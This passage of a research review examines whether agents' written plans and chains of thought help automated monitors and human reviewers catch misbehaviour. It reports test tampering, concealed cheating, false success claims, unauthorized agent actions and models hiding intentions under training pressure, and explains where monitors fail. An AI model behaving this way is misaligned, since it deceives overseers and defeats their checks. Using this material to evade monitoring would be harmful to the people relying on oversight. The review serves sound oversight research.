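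Boppana and colleagues found the same split in much larger models. On exam questions that mostly test recall, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B had often settled on an answer near the start of their reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy started near chance and rose as the reasoning went on. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, larger models tended to settle earlier on the recall questions, so less may remain undecided when a stronger model starts writing.

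On this view, the results for agents are less contradictory. A model can often tell whether a listed tool fits a request as soon as it has read both. Finding a route past walls and a locked door takes more steps, and judging whether a remark would help a conversation may require weighing several things at once.

Training also matters. Mendi and Bent trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to announce its decision without reasoning. In that copy, the probe scored 0.997 at the end of the prompt, while the text classifier scored 0.621 on the same decisions. The probe's high score was unavoidable because the decision is the next token, but it shows that the same network can decide immediately if trained to. Training can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, since both models in the tool-call study reason before acting, as Qwen3-8B did in the conversation study.

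An early probe could still be detecting cues in the prompt. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that a deterministic model's activations depend entirely on its input, so a probe can't find information in them that the input lacks. The question is whether the network has already turned that information into a choice. If a prompt lists no tools, for example, a probe could predict "no tool call" just by detecting the empty list.

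The tool-call study is open to this objection. Its main results don't compare the probe with a text classifier. Its BFCL test also mixed a collection of requests that a tool could handle with another in which the tools were irrelevant, so a probe could do well by telling the two collections apart. Mendi and Bent found that mixing sources this way inflated their own early scores, so they compared only similar conversations. When they used complete conversations instead of short extracts, they did find a modest early signal beyond the text.

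The tool-call probe probably detected more than irrelevant cues, because steering with a direction derived from the same activations changed the models' decisions. Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B seem to have leaned toward a decision before they reasoned, but an AUROC above 0.9 probably overstates how firmly they had decided.

### A required answer format

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) comes closest to testing a required field, though the evidence is preliminary. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. In some conditions, the prompt required the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), which includes a field for the action.

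With an assigned role alone, 36 of 40 sampled replies were wrong. With the STAR format added, all 40 were wrong. The difference of four replies could easily be chance, though Jo suggests that the early action slot locks the model into its answer. When the prompt also described the user's situation, adding STAR made no difference.

Jo then used an activation oracle on 22 of the replies, some of them in the STAR format. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given the activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time. The model may therefore have leaned toward walking in both groups but still recommended driving in a few replies.

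The method is sensitive to how the question is worded, though. As a check, Jo asked the oracle about activations that included the recommendation itself. It gave the right answer for 11 of 16 replies when asked whether the model would say walk or drive, but for only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give. Jo also didn't report separate readings for the structured replies, so the experiment can't show whether the format made the model commit earlier.

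### What a plan field may record

When an agent fills in a plan field, it may be recording a choice it has already made, or making the choice by writing it down. No study appears to have probed a required plan field directly to find out which.

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) is the closest work on agents. Mehta and Datta interrupted Llama-3.1-70B early in ALFWorld household tasks and asked it for a step-by-step plan in ordinary text. They then replayed the same actions and observations with and without that exchange and compared the activations before each action. They measured the difference as one minus the cosine similarity, so two sets of activations that point in the same direction have a difference of zero. The difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

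This is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a plan loses influence as other material accumulates. From the second action on, the replay without the plan still contained the thought the agent had written after planning, and that thought may have repeated part of the plan. The two histories also differed in length. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking. Because Mehta and Datta did not record activations while the model was writing the plan, their results don't show whether it had already chosen its actions.

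The plan field's position in the reply probably matters a lot. In the grid world, half of the reasoning typically came after the preference had settled, so a plan written after free-form reasoning is likely to record a choice already made, at least for the first action. If the model writes the plan first and the task is one where reasoning helps, writing the plan is more likely to form the choice. Later actions are less certain in either case, because they depend on files and test results that the agent hasn't seen yet. Even a plan that only records a choice stays in the context, so it can affect what the agent does next, as the transplanted reasoning did in the grid world.

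Developers can partly check whether the prompt alone determines an agent's choice without looking inside the network. The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. Suppose the agent receives the same report about `mean` 20 times and writes a reproduction test in 12 of the runs. No probe at the end of the prompt could separate those 12 runs from the other 8. Something later, such as the random choice of tokens in the reasoning or the plan, must have caused the difference. If the agent writes a reproduction test all 20 times, the result is inconclusive, because the prompt may have already determined the choice or the reasoning may reach the same conclusion every time.

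A full experiment would probe the agent before any reasoning, just before the plan field, at the end of the plan and before the relevant command, and compare each result with that of a classifier given only the text so far. If the probe could already predict the reproduction test just before the plan field, and did no better at the end of the plan, the plan would probably be a record of a decision already made. If the probe's score rose sharply while the agent was writing the plan, researchers would still need Han and colleagues' check, because the probe might only be detecting that the agent is about to write the word "reproduce". The researchers would then have to change the plan and see whether the agent still writes the test.

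## Tests of whether plan text helps an automated monitor

A plan can help a monitor even if it just records a decision the network had already made, because the monitor only needs text that differs between bad runs and good ones. To measure how much the text adds, researchers run a monitor on the same agent twice, once with only the actions and once with the plan or chain of thought as well.

### Detection and false alarms

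Suppose an agent makes 1,000 repairs like the one to `mean`, and in 20 of them it gets its test to pass by deleting the line that checks the result. Agents also edit tests for good reasons, so a monitor that sees only the edits will miss some of the 20 and flag some honest repairs. Researchers often combine the two kinds of error in a score called g-mean², which in its simplest form is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

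This table uses made-up numbers for four monitors.

| What the monitor sees | Tampering caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Share of alarms that are real | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 49 | 17% | 0.48 |
| Actions and plan | 11 | 49 | 18% | 0.52 |
| Actions and free-form reasoning | 16 | 49 | 25% | 0.76 |
| The same, with a more suspicious monitor | 18 | 196 | 8% | 0.72 |

The plan helps the monitor little in this example because the agent would write "rerun the test and add further cases" in almost any run, honest or not. Its free-form reasoning is more likely to contain a sentence like "the test still fails, so I'll remove the check".

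The more suspicious monitor catches two more cases, but reviewers have to read 214 alarms instead of 65. Its combined score falls only slightly, so the score alone reflects little of that extra work. Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate, as in the first three rows, avoids this problem.

All four monitors see the actions. A monitor that read only the text would miss cases like those in *Lumen-bench*, where some agents refused a request in words while carrying it out.

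### Reasoning compared with actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) made this comparison with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, the monitor must determine whether an added influence, such as a hint, changed the model's answer. In others, it must identify which steps the model took to solve a problem with only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed. In the rest, it must predict something a program can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

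In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more computing time helped more when it could read the reasoning, at least in a test with OpenAI's o4-mini. Results were weakest on Scruples, a set of moral judgements in which the model may go along with a user's wrong suggestion. The reasoning of OpenAI's models revealed very little in that test.

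The large gain in these results came from the reasoning that precedes the model's reply. A plan in a JSON reply is part of the visible answer, which the monitors without the chain of thought also received. The results therefore do not show that a plan field would help as much.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a plan field. After a model had replied, OpenAI asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitoring improved more when the monitor received the model's reasoning about the follow-up question than when it received only the answer. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers but revealed more in their reasoning. The researchers tried only a few questions and call the results preliminary. A plan field resembles the follow-up answer more than the reasoning, because the model writes the plan and the answer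 for someone else to read.

Visible explanations can still help a monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation before writing anything. One small model became harder to monitor with more passes, and on some tasks the decline was larger for monitors that saw only its final answers than for those that read its reasoning. In examples the researchers selected, the final answers had become shorter or lost their explanations. Requiring an explanation might have preserved some of that evidence, but the model could also have written an uninformative one.

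An apparent decline in monitorability can also be a statistical artefact. When researchers add an influence to a question, they can only score the monitor if the influence really changes the model's answers. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the measured change was positive. But if an influence has no effect, the measured change will still be positive about half the time by chance, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

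Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this had produced a misleading drop on a test of whether models deliberately give wrong answers, during one of OpenAI's large training runs. They now use 60% of the samples to select questions and the rest to score the monitor. They report no score if fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, as happened in the later part of the run.

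### Weaker results for newer models

The newest models show a decline in monitorability even with better statistics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. According to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, even monitors with the full context did significantly worse at most output lengths. The visible reply, where a plan field would be, evidently did not make up for the information missing from the reasoning.

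*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what the three leading American developers publish about monitoring. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The media have reported that Astra has a looped design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

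Davies and Bearman call the improvement a monitor gets from reading the chain of thought "uplift". They recommend that developers report separate results for monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or everything. All three developers already publish some such comparison, but they use different tasks and measures, so nobody can use the figures to rank their models. A developer who required a plan field could add the plan as a separate condition.

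After an incident in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said that its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity. This is the developer's own judgement after the event, but it concerns real agent activity rather than a benchmark. OpenAI has since added monitoring to all external use of Astra in which the model has tools.

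### Why a tidy plan can leave out what matters

A plan can be easy to read and still add little, partly because legibility (how easily a person can follow a text) is different from coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning it contains). Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade each property from 0 to 4.

The grading covered only difficult questions that the model had answered correctly, because a model may not need its written reasoning on easy questions, and a low grade on a wrong answer may mean only that the model was confused.

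Free-form reasoning scored very high on both coverage and legibility. Of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage, at 99.4% of the maximum, and scored 99.8% for legibility. Qwen3 235B had the lowest scores, at 95.3% for coverage and 97.3% for legibility. Most lapses were in coverage. For instance, GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a solution that its reasoning had never mentioned.

The four-step plan for `mean` would probably get 4 for legibility but only 1 for coverage. "Handle the empty list inside mean()" leaves out the main decision, which is whether the function should return zero, return nothing or raise a clearer error. A reader with only the plan could not tell which patch the agent would write.

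Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, combine the two grades by taking their geometric mean. The plan would then score

$$\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$$

out of 4. Better formatting couldn't raise this, because the legibility grade is already at its maximum. Only more of the relevant reasoning could.

The comparison slightly favors the chain of thought. An agent that hasn't yet opened `stats.py` can't include reasoning it hasn't done in its plan, whereas the chain of thought for an exam question continues until the answer. If the agent updated its plan after reading the file, the plan could include more of the reasoning behind the decision.

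Text can also leave out a lot and still be enough for a monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 while multiplying large numbers. The reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that can multiply will follow it. In the repair of `mean`, a monitor can guess that the agent will open the file before editing it, but not that it will delete the check.

How much text a monitor needs depends on what it is meant to detect. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* used three methods to train models to reason more briefly. In 11 of 15 settings, the reasoning became significantly less useful for predicting the model's answers to similar questions, mainly because the answers had become less consistent. One model trained to reason briefly still named a patient's glucose level as the main risk factor for diabetes,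 but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose level.

Monitors could nevertheless still mostly detect when a user's preference or a misleading medical cue had changed an answer. Reporting such an influence may take only a sentence, and the trained models wrote that sentence about as often as before. Monitoring got worse only when the reasoning was very heavily compressed. The decline depended more on the reasoning's length relative to the same model's usual reasoning than on its absolute length.

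Anwar and colleagues found that shortening did reduce the combined grade for legibility and coverage. GPT-OSS-120B's grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The results are compatible because a model can drop several steps of a derivation and still mention that a user's suggestion influenced it. A short plan could be enough for some monitoring tasks, provided the agent mentions what the monitor is looking for.

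Plans may have an advantage when free-form reasoning becomes hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that in a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled without them. A plan in ordinary English would at least be easier to read than reasoning like that.

### How well models control what they write

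A monitor is also less reliable if the model can choose what the text reveals. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tests this indirectly, by giving models instructions about how to reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as "solve this genetics problem without mentioning the word chromosome in your reasoning".

The full test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with one instruction, such as using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more, while longer reasoning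 and more reinforcement learning reduced compliance. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

The same models followed such instructions much more readily in their final outputs. Since a plan field is part of the output, this suggests that a model can shape its plan more easily than its free-form reasoning. However, the experiments did not include plan fields.

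The agent that deletes the check from its test might mention the deletion in its reasoning but leave it out of a plan meant for a colleague. Differences in training make this more plausible. OpenAI explains that when an ordinary chat model thinks "step by step" in its reply, the text has to meet the same standards of helpfulness and harmlessness as any other reply. Reasoning models are trained to treat their chain of thought as a private space, where nobody penalizes what they write. A plan field is part of the reply, so it has to meet the standards for replies.

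However, a model that can shape a text may not use that ability to hide something. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) also question what the low compliance scores mean in *The First Few Tokens Matter*. They found that models start their reasoning in nearly the same way every time. Qwen3-32B, for example, put more than 99% of the probability on "Okay" as its first word. A model that always opens this way immediately fails an instruction to write in capitals, even if it could have followed the instruction later. When they prevented the usual opening and supplied an example, average compliance rose by 34 to 41 percentage points. Low scores may therefore underestimate how much control models have over the rest of their reasoning.

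Van Deventer and colleagues then compared 12 models to see whether those that controlled their reasoning better were harder to monitor. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The table shows two of their six evaluations.

| Instruction about the reasoning | Naming the theorems used in physics problems | Detecting the effect of hints on science questions |
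|---|---|---|
| Additions and style, such as numbering sentences or writing in Spanish | 0.29 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Leaving out a given word | −0.55 | −0.35 |
| Avoiding the first person | −0.37 | −0.13 |

In these two evaluations, models that were better at adding things or changing the style were easier to monitor, while models that were better at leaving things out were harder to monitor. Results from the other four evaluations were less consistent. On Scruples, for example, models that were better at any of these kinds of control were easier to monitor.

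With only 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of the negative correlations in the table does. Several evaluations also gave nearly all the models very high or very low scores, which makes the rankings unreliable. Van Deventer and colleagues present the correlations as descriptive and did not test whether any model deliberately avoided a monitor.

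Even so, the distinction matters for plans. A schema mostly requires additions and stylistic changes, such as numbered steps, fixed labels and a particular order. A model's skill at producing these is no reason to trust its plan less, but its ability to leave out a relevant fact is a greater concern.

The advantage of free-form reasoning may also be shrinking for some models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than its predecessors. Anthropic found a slight increase for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found none for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. If a model can shape both texts equally well, the plan is nearly as useful to a monitor as the reasoning, but only because the reasoning has become less informative.

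None of these studies gave the same monitor both a structured plan and free-form reasoning from the same agent. The evidence that a plan would reveal less is therefore indirect and comes mostly from comparing private reasoning with visible answers. A direct test would also have to vary the text's format separately from where it appears, since a numbered plan in the private reasoning might reveal as much as ordinary prose there.

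### Training that hides or reveals

Training can make written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content in a model's chain of thought may lead it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. OpenAI says it avoids applying such penalties directly to the reasoning of its frontier models.

A plan field could come under the same pressure in ordinary training. Developers train models on the quality of their replies, and a reviewer who sees "delete the failing check" in a plan will probably mark the reply down. The model could then learn to stop deleting checks, or to keep deleting them while writing a more acceptable plan. A developer who wants to use plans for monitoring would have to exclude them from what training rewards or penalizes, which is awkward if users also see and judge them.

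Anwar and colleagues tried the opposite approach and trained models to write reasoning that reveals more about their output. Their measure is conditional mutual information, $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which is how much the reasoning $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the output $O$ once the prompt $X$ is known. To estimate it, they sample $n$ pairs of reasoning and output for the same prompt. They then check how much more likely each output is after its own reasoning than after the average of all $n$ samples:

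$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose an agent repairs `mean` honestly in one run and deletes the check in another. If each outcome has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other run's reasoning, its average probability is 0.5. The part in brackets is then $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59.

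Now suppose the agent writes the same four-step plan in both runs. Each outcome has the same probability after either copy of the plan, so the bracket is $\log(1) = 0$. The plan adds no information for a monitor that already has the prompt, even if every step is true and the agent follows them all. The pledges that Kang and colleagues collected had nearly the same weakness, because almost every agent promised to comply. A required format could further reduce the information in plans if it makes them more uniform, as a structured format did with open-ended answers.

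Anwar and colleagues used this quantity as a reward, concentrating on the least informative reasoning. They also limited how much training could change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning. Without that limit, the model might raise its reward by giving ordinary words private meanings that no monitor could read. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't teach the model what a particular monitor looks for.

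The harshest test started with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that the researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on short programming tasks and conceal it. A cheating program passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones. The monitor read only the model's reasoning.

| | Before training | With the reward alone | With the reward and the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
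| Programs that were correct | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Cheating detected | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

The full method raised detection from almost zero to 37% with few additional false alarms. Using the reward without the limit raised detection further, but the monitor then flagged a fifth of the programs that contained no cheating. This version scored higher on g-mean², at about 0.44 compared with 0.36, but produced less than half as many correct programs.

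Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less often. Undetected cheating fell from about 85 of every 100 programs before training to about 17 after the full method. If only the detection rate had changed, it would have fallen to 54. Anwar and colleagues note that their method can work by making the model reveal its strategy or by moving it toward a different strategy and the reasoning that goes with it. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the programs that still cheated after training.

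The method also restored some of the legibility and coverage that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when trained to reason briefly. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. All of this training was on free-form reasoning. The same reward could in principle apply to a plan field, but these experiments did not test whether it would make plans more specific.

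### Alarms that measure the plan without reading it

Some monitors detect ordinary failure rather than misbehaviour, and may use a plan without interpreting its text. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) monitored an agent on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. One part of the agent checked whether the task was possible, then a planner wrote a list of milestones and an executor carried them out with the mouse and keyboard. All three parts used Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent fully completed 290 tasks and failed 71.

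The agent's own reports were almost no help in finding the failures. It ended 64 of the 71 by claiming success, and it never used the command for reporting failure. Of its 331 claims of success, 267 (80.7%) were true. Its success rate across all tasks was 80.3%, so a claim of success was almost no evidence that it had succeeded.

Signals from before the first action did a little better. Kumar and colleagues predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.69 using only information from the initial check. Adding information from the planning stage raised this to 0.74. With only 71 failures in the sample, a gain this small could be due to chance.

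The planning signals were the plan's length, its number of milestones and the planner's effort, none of which depends on what the plan says. They probably work because hard tasks tend to need longer plans, so a monitor could get the same information from a plan whose steps were wrong. A developer who required every plan to have four steps might remove part of this signal.

During the run, CURA gives each step a risk score $S_t$ based on the agent's text, its effort and changes on the screen. It then keeps a running total:

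$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

One odd step soon fades from the total, but a series of them pushes it over a threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate would not exceed 10%. The actual rate was 6.6%. The alarm caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the agent stopped. In a comparison under the same 10% limit, CURA caught 41% of failures, and an alarm based only on the number of tokens written caught 34%.

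Phrases that suggested trouble, such as "going in circles" or "different approach", appeared in the agent's reasoning in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, although failed runs were 2.4 times as long. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions matched its words by counting the steps at which it wrote that it needed a new approach and then repeated a recent action.

These signals hardly improved the prediction, though. Using only the run's length and token count, the AUROC after the run was 0.794. Adding the signals from the reasoning and a count of how often the agent pressed Escape raised it to 0.797. OpenAI's gains were much larger, but its monitors were language models that could interpret the text, while CURA searched it for 16 fixed patterns. OpenAI's monitors were also meant to detect deliberate cheating, which an agent may well mention in its reasoning.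 CURA was meant to predict failure, and an agent that doesn't realize it has failed can't report it. Kumar and colleagues did not test for deliberate deception and found no evidence of it.

The alarm was most useful as a signal to get a better plan. When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the planner with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on the runs that CURA selected, the number of fully completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. If they had known exactly which runs would fail, the same replacement would have raised it to 313. Some of the additional tasks might have succeeded on any second attempt, but the executor model stayed the same, so at least part of the gain probably came from the new plans.

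## Studies of people who review plans

Unlike an automated monitor, a person who reviews a plan knows what they wanted the agent to do, so they can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts. In experiments, however, people have often approved wrong plans and have sometimes introduced errors into correct ones.

### Editing a plan before the agent carries it out

The largest experiment is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 online participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 Turbo in a simulated environment. For each of six everyday tasks, the assistant wrote a numbered plan, and software then turned each main step into a single action. The initial plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

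Participants worked in four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. The table shows the percentage of tasks with a correct outcome.

| Task | Initial plan | Neither | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
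| TV repair booking | flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Alarms | correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Flights | correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The answers are easiest to interpret for the two groups that couldn't edit plans, because everyone in them saw the same ones. Averaged over the tasks, 87% of these participants trusted the flawed plans, the same share as trusted the correct ones.

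The flawed credit card plan still led to the right outcome 78% of the time without any help, so trusting it was not always a mistake. The currency plan was a clearer failure. It put two transactions into one step, but the software took only one action per step, so it always missed one. Without editing, nobody got a correct outcome, yet 80% to 89% of participants trusted the plan. The steps look sensible, and to see the problem, a reviewer had to remember from the tutorial how the software would interpret them.

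Editing the plan significantly improved the outcome only for the currency task. It significantly worsened the outcome for the alarm task, because some participants introduced errors into a correct plan. Plan quality also fell for the flight and trip tasks.

Checking each action helped in the Japan trip task, where the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan could not have prevented that error. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 still ended with a wrong result.

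Neither kind of involvement made people's trust more accurate. Involvement also increased their mental workload and made them less confident about the stage they had worked on. The participants had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The study also used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is an old model. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers wouldn't necessarily be better at noticing the rest.

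### Planners that explain or revise their plans

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary study in which 30 people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional search program that was always right. The rest came from three versions of a planner based on GPT-4o, which was right half the time. One version gave only the plan, another added an explanation, and the third let the participant choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan. Each person judged two plans from each planner.

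| Planner | Correct judgements, out of 2 | Trust at the end, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Search program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| GPT-4o, plan only | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 | no significant difference from plan only |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.45 |

The explanations significantly improved people's judgements, but they also revealed whether the plan was correct. A typical explanation was that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball, and participants read this before accepting or rejecting the plan. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. An agent that doesn't know its plan is wrong couldn't provide one like that, so the result doesn't show that an agent's own explanations help reviewers.

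Trust was higher and accuracy lower with rewriting, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the drop in accuracy amounts to about four judgements out of 60. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan must be better. A study of this size can detect large effects, such as the much higher trust in the search program, but smaller ones need further testing. The study also covers only one type of puzzle.

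The search program's score is also weak evidence that participants could detect incorrect plans. All its plans were correct, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored 2 out of 2.

### Feeling informed and catching errors

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the agent, while detection is their ability to find its mistakes. To measure them separately, researchers can plant errors in some of the agent's work, show the plan to a random half of the reviewers, and record both their decisions and their confidence. For each group, they then calculate

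$$\text{discrimination} = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{flawed}) - \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{sound})$$

We subtract the rejection rate for sound plans because a plan could make reviewers more suspicious of everything. If we count distrust as rejection, the participants in the 2025 experiment who couldn't edit plans rejected 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their discrimination was zero.

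Suppose researchers tested this with patches for a bug in `mean`. According to the bug report, the function should give a clear error, but half of the patches make it return zero instead. The plan would have reassured reviewers without helping them if those who saw it were more confident than those who didn't, but no better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found by browsing the web. Half of the answers were wrong. For some answers, the employees saw the usual record of planning steps, actions and screenshots. For others, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the checklist and 35 of 48 without it. But when they accepted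 a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

The size of that increase is very uncertain because so few people took part. One possible cause is that the checklist showed a green tick whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. However, people who correctly rejected an answer did so faster with the checklist, taking about 230 seconds instead of 271.

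An earlier test by the same researchers, again with 12 people, is more relevant to plans. It compared several ways of summarizing a finished task. Reviewers caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

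People can miss a bad step when the overall process looks sensible. In another of their tests, the agent had to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. A plan to "look up the ticket prices" would have read the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

Programmers can miss errors and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the checks provided. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

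Time spent was a much better guide than confidence to whether participants had caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These reviewers saw finished code, and the experiment didn't vary whether they had a plan, so it can't show how much a plan would have helped.

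The evidence is better on whether reading a model's reasoning makes people accept wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers received suggestions from an AI system about tutoring decisions. Adding written reasoning significantly increased how often they followed wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong and they saw its reasoning without any highlighted text, tutors made the wrong decision 75% of the time and online workers 80%. The difference between the groups was not significant, so the tutors' expertise helped them little in that condition.

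Other studies found that people who trusted a system more caught fewer of its errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed chains of thought, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's answer was wrong and better when it was right. These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way, since someone who misses an error has no reason to lose trust.

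All of these studies concern explanations of an answer. A plan written before the work starts may mislead reviewers less, because there is no result yet to justify.

### What approval records show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

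An approval rate on its own doesn't show how carefully people review, because it also depends on how good the proposals are:

$$\Pr(\text{approve}) = \Pr(\text{sound})\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{sound}) + \Pr(\text{flawed})\Pr(\text{approve} \mid \text{flawed})$$

Users could approve 97% of commands because 3% are harmful and they reject only those, or because they approve nearly everything without reading it, even if a fifth of the commands are harmful.

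The published rejection rate of 39% suggests that users read the plans, or at least that they don't approve them automatically. It doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, because users may reject a good plan when they have changed their mind or want to add a preference.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Inattention therefore probably explains some of the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

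The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval, as it could with a human reviewer.

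Anthropic doesn't report a similar experiment with plans. It could run one by replacing a single step with a harmful or mistaken one and counting how many users object. The 39% is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch.

### Departures from what the user approved

Even a careful review is of limited use if the agent doesn't follow the approved plan. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined the records of nine pieces of work with Claude Code across seven of their own projects. They had to approve a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent began each one. Almost all of these controls were instructions to the model they were supposed to restrain.

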